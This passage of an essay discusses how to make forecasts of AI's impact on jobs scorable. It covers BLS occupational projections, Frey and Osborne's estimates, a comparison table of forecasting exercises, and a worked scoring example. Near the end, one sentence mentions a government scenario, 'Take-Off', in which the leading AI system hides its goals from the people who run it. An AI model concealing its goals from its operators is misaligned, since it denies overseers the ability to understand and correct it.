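| Personal financial advisors | +17.1% | Older clients prefer human advisors |
| Lawyers | +5.2% | People must still review AI output |
| All occupations | +4.0% | |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +1.2% | AI speeds up document review |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | −4.4% | AI estimates damage from photographs |
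| Auto damage insurance appraisers | −9.2% | The same software works on cars |

Every line of the BLS employment projections has an occupational code, a data set, and start and end dates, and the list includes occupations projected to grow as well as ones projected to shrink. The reasons behind the projections can also be checked. If the number of developers rises by the projected 18% while spending on software stagnates, the BLS will have been right for the wrong reason. The projections lack only a range and a probability.

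The BLS has already published employment for 2025, so we can check progress. If growth were steady, the number of developers would have grown by about 3.3% in the first two years. Slower growth would be a warning but would not yet make the projection wrong, because the BLS projects only the end point.

Machovec and colleagues defend the agency's caution with two old cases. In the 2010s the BLS rightly chose not to lower its truck driver projections to account for self-driving vehicles, and the number of drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023. The second case reflects less well on the BLS than they suggest. When digital cameras arrived, the BLS projected that jobs for photographic process workers would fall by 23.6% from 2004 to 2014, but they fell by two thirds, from 86,300 to 28,800. The BLS had identified the right technology and occupation but missed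 most of the loss, much as it did with telemarketers and programmers.

The BLS still adjusts its employment projections for AI "conservatively", according to its August 2026 factsheet, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. Most of the adjustments concern computing, media, business administration and legal services. If the BLS published each adjusted projection with and without the AI adjustment, checkers could see whether the adjustment had reduced the error.

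On the same day, the BLS released a separate product that sorts every occupation into one of four levels of AI exposure, from low to very high. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains that the agency combined five sources, three estimates of what AI could do and two measures of what people actually use AI models for. It also lists what a category does not forecast, including employment, wages, adoption and the replacement of workers. A similar list alongside Frey and Osborne's 47% would have made it harder for newspapers to present the figure as a forecast of lost jobs.

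Given that disclaimer, the categories can't be scored on their own, but they could be tested together with the projections. If AI displaces workers faster than the BLS assumed, occupations with very high exposure should fall short of their 2025–35 projections by more than occupations with low exposure do. Anyone can write down this test now, nine years before the final data are available.

| Exercise | Dates | What can be measured | Condition | Scorable in December 2026 |
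|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | 2030 | AI's level on the OECD's indicators | None for ability; no claims about jobs | Nothing yet |
| Government Office for Science | 2030, some events in 2028–29 | Unemployment, if someone defines "recession-era" | No UK policy action | Nothing on jobs |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Month by month to 2027 | Benchmarks, revenue, company values, share prices | Unclear until August 2026 | Most numbers for 2025 and 2026 |
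| Karger and colleagues | About 5 and 25 years ahead | Economic growth, participation | Three rates of AI progress | Very little |
| Machovec and colleagues | 2033 | Jobs in each occupation | Technology changes at its past pace | Progress to 2025 |

The exercise with the most checkable numbers for 2026 includes almost no measurable claims about jobs, and the one with the best job numbers is based on the assumption that the rapid change described in the others won't happen.

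### Rules for authors

Authors should make separate claims about what AI will be able to do, how many employers will use it, and what will happen to employment. If a scenario turns out to be wrong, readers can then see which claim failed. Frey and Osborne's study makes only the first kind of claim, and readers added the other two.

Each claim needs a data set and a date. "Employment of cleaners" could mean the figure in the BLS's employer survey or the one in its projections files, which differ by hundreds of thousands of cleaners. Authors should also say when they finished writing. British officials wrote their earlier AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025, so a checker who went by the publication date would wrongly assume they knew about developments in between. The original document should also include a rule for merging or splitting occupation codes in case the Standard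 Occupational Classification changes before the end date.

A range can be scored only if its author states how likely the outcome is to fall inside it, such as 80%, because the interval score depends on that probability. A team that won't assign a probability to each scenario can still state how often it expects the whole set to contain the outcome. A range that starts near zero, like McKinsey's for automated working hours, also needs an explanation of what a result near zero would mean.

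The model behind a scenario should be public and in a form that outsiders can run. It can be as simple as one line of arithmetic, such as the number of jobs lost for each additional percentage point of adoption. Outsiders can't run the model behind McKinsey's 2017 work.

It is easier to choose a baseline when writing a scenario than after the results are in, when everyone can see which baseline makes the forecast look good. For occupations, the obvious baseline is constant employment shares, and the BLS projections are harder to beat. Karger and colleagues set a good example by comparing their respondents' answers with official growth forecasts.

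Finally, authors who name occupations at risk should also name some that they consider safe. Without those, nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate.

### One sentence, rewritten

"Transformation Economy" describes, in its summary, AI systems that "displace large proportions of cognitive workers by 2030". The date is clear, but the other terms are too vague to score. It is unclear whether a worker who retires early counts as displaced, "large proportions" could mean 10% or 60%, and "cognitive workers" could mean most workers, since most jobs involve some cognitive work.

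A scenario that can be scored needs four claims. All the numbers here are invented, and the data are American because the BLS's exposure categories give a ready-made list of occupations.

| Claim | Measure | What the author commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | By the end of 2029, AI agents complete at least half of 400 remote jobs, drawn at random from freelance websites, to a standard that clients accept | Probability 0.7 |
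| Adoption | From 2025 to 2029, the share of firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rises by at least 20 percentage points | Probability 0.6 |
| Employment | Change in jobs from 2025 to 2030 in occupations that the BLS rated "very high" for AI exposure in August 2026, from its projections files | 2% minus 0.6 points for each point of extra adoption, give or take 8 points, with 80% confidence |
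| Safe occupations | The same, for occupations rated "low" | +4%, give or take 5 points, with 80% confidence |

If adoption rises by exactly 20 points, the predicted change in employment is −10%, with a range from −18% to −2%. The baseline is that both groups keep their share of all jobs. On its current timetable, the BLS will publish the 2030 figures in late summer 2031.

Suppose the agents pass the test and adoption rises by 20 points. The two probabilities then have Brier penalties of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, both lower than the 0.25 for answering 0.5. Suppose also that total employment grows by 2%, the very exposed occupations shrink by 5%, and the safe ones grow by 5%. The author's central figures are off by 5 points and 1 point, and the baseline's are off by 7 and 3. The skill score is 1 − (5 + 1)/(7 + 3), or 40%.

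Both outcomes also fall inside the author's ranges, but this earns little credit because a range of the same width around the baseline, from −6% to +10%, would also have contained the 5% fall. The credit here comes from the central figures.

Suppose instead that adoption rises by only 5 points and employment in the very exposed occupations grows by 3%. The headline figure of −10% is then off by 13 points. The published formula gives −1% at the actual adoption, so 9 of those points come from the adoption forecast and 4 from the link between adoption and jobs. The author can't dismiss the 9 points as a failed assumption, because the adoption claim was a forecast with its own probability, and it receives a penalty of 0.36.

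Writing the claims this way required numbers that the original wording did not, and each of them can be disputed. A colleague might object that 0.6 points per point of adoption is far too high, or that AI could displace freelancers before it affects employees. The phrase "large proportions" is too vague to allow either objection.

### Where the comparison with 2013 breaks down

Read as forecasts of job losses, the estimates from 2013–2021 were far too high. Those errors are evidence that today's scenarios are also exaggerated only if the same causes still apply, and one of the main causes has changed.

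Frey and Osborne assumed that machines would struggle with cluttered surroundings, creativity and social intelligence. Broady and colleagues review how much machines have improved in each area. In a 2024 experiment they describe, people rated ChatGPT 3.5's jokes at least as funny as jokes by humans. Spotify has announced that most of its developers now review AI-written code instead of writing code themselves. Other researchers report that AI systems detect and respond to emotional cues about as well as people do, and sometimes better. Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas can rebalance when it reaches for something and recover after dropping an object, without separate training for each task.

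The barriers to writing and programming have clearly weakened more than the barriers to physical work, although the evidence is uneven. Jokes are a small part of creative work, a robot demonstration doesn't show that a robot can clean hotel rooms at a profit, and firms have reasons to advertise their use of AI. The Government Office for Science expects automation of physical labour to lag behind that of cognitive labour in the future too, even in its more extreme scenarios.

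The list of exposed occupations has changed. Scores based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot now put writing, editing, programming, sales and customer service among the most exposed kinds of work. Broady and colleagues say that Frey and Osborne had rated many of these as relatively safe. Frey and Osborne did give writers and authors a low score of 0.04, but they gave telemarketers 0.99 and retail salespeople 0.92, so the two methods agree on part of sales work. Someone who chose a writing career in 2013 because of its low score reasonably relied on the best-known estimate available, and now works in one of the occupations most exposed to AI.

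This is why the old results can't be applied to current AI. Data on writers' employment up to 2019 come from a time when machines could not write well, so they are no evidence of what employers will do now that machines can. The job losses predicted for the 2010s may also not have happened in good part because robots were expensive and slow to install, whereas a firm can start using a language model in an afternoon.

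Forecasters of AI progress have also erred in both directions recently, so discounting every forecast for hype would be a mistake. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, but the actual score was 81%. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisited predictions made in January and found that the one about how long a software task AI could handle already looked too conservative by early March.

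Some causes of the old error may well persist. Lower prices can still create enough demand to keep people employed, and firms still have to reorganise before a new tool saves them much labour. Machovec and colleagues point out that displacement has usually taken longer than technologists expected. Scenario writers therefore have good reason to put a long delay, with a range around it, between AI gaining an ability and employment changing. But these reasons don't establish how long the delay will be for a technology that can help write the software needed to install it, and the BLS itself now says that AI could make technological progress faster than in the past.

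The tests used to score older automation scenarios also work for AI scenarios, but we can't assume the results will be the same. Early signs of weaker hiring among young people in jobs exposed to AI fit both a scenario of gradual displacement and one in which the effect stays small. As of 2026, there is no data from an economy with AI this capable to show which is right.

### The case for stories that nobody scores

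The Government Office for Science has a serious argument for leaving probabilities out of its scenarios. It distinguishes risk, where people can learn the odds from more data, from deep uncertainty, where they don't know the range of possible outcomes. A probability for the "Take-Off" scenario would have almost no evidence behind it, but officials might plan around it as if it were reliable. The office would rather they test how a policy performs in each of the five scenarios.

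That exercise is useful even if none of the stories comes true. Suppose a ministry tests its unemployment benefits against "Transformation Economy" and finds that its computers can't process claims from office workers who all lose their jobs in the same quarter. The weakness is real whether the chance of such a quarter is 2% or 40%, and fixing it may be cheap. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* similarly describes its five scenarios as diverse starting points for better policy, chosen partly because they provoke thought.

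Requiring measurable claims could also narrow what people write about, because scenarios would focus on things that are easy to score, such as job counts. In "Take-Off", the leading AI system hides its goals from the people who run it, which no statistical agency will ever track. Leaving that idea out because it can't be scored would make the scenario tidier but worse.

These arguments justify using unscored stories for planning, but not quoting them as evidence of what will happen. That kind of quoting turned a 2013 estimate of the share of jobs that machines could do into a prediction of mass unemployment. An organisation that wants both a planning story and claims that can be scored can use the story in workshops and list the claims, with dates, in a short annex. Energy and climate researchers already do something similar. The Centre for Future Generations points to Shell's energy scenarios,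 which combine stories with a numerical model of the energy system, and to the narratives that climate scientists use alongside their emissions pathways.

A ministry could also record which plans it changed after reading the scenarios at a workshop, then check five years later whether the changes helped.
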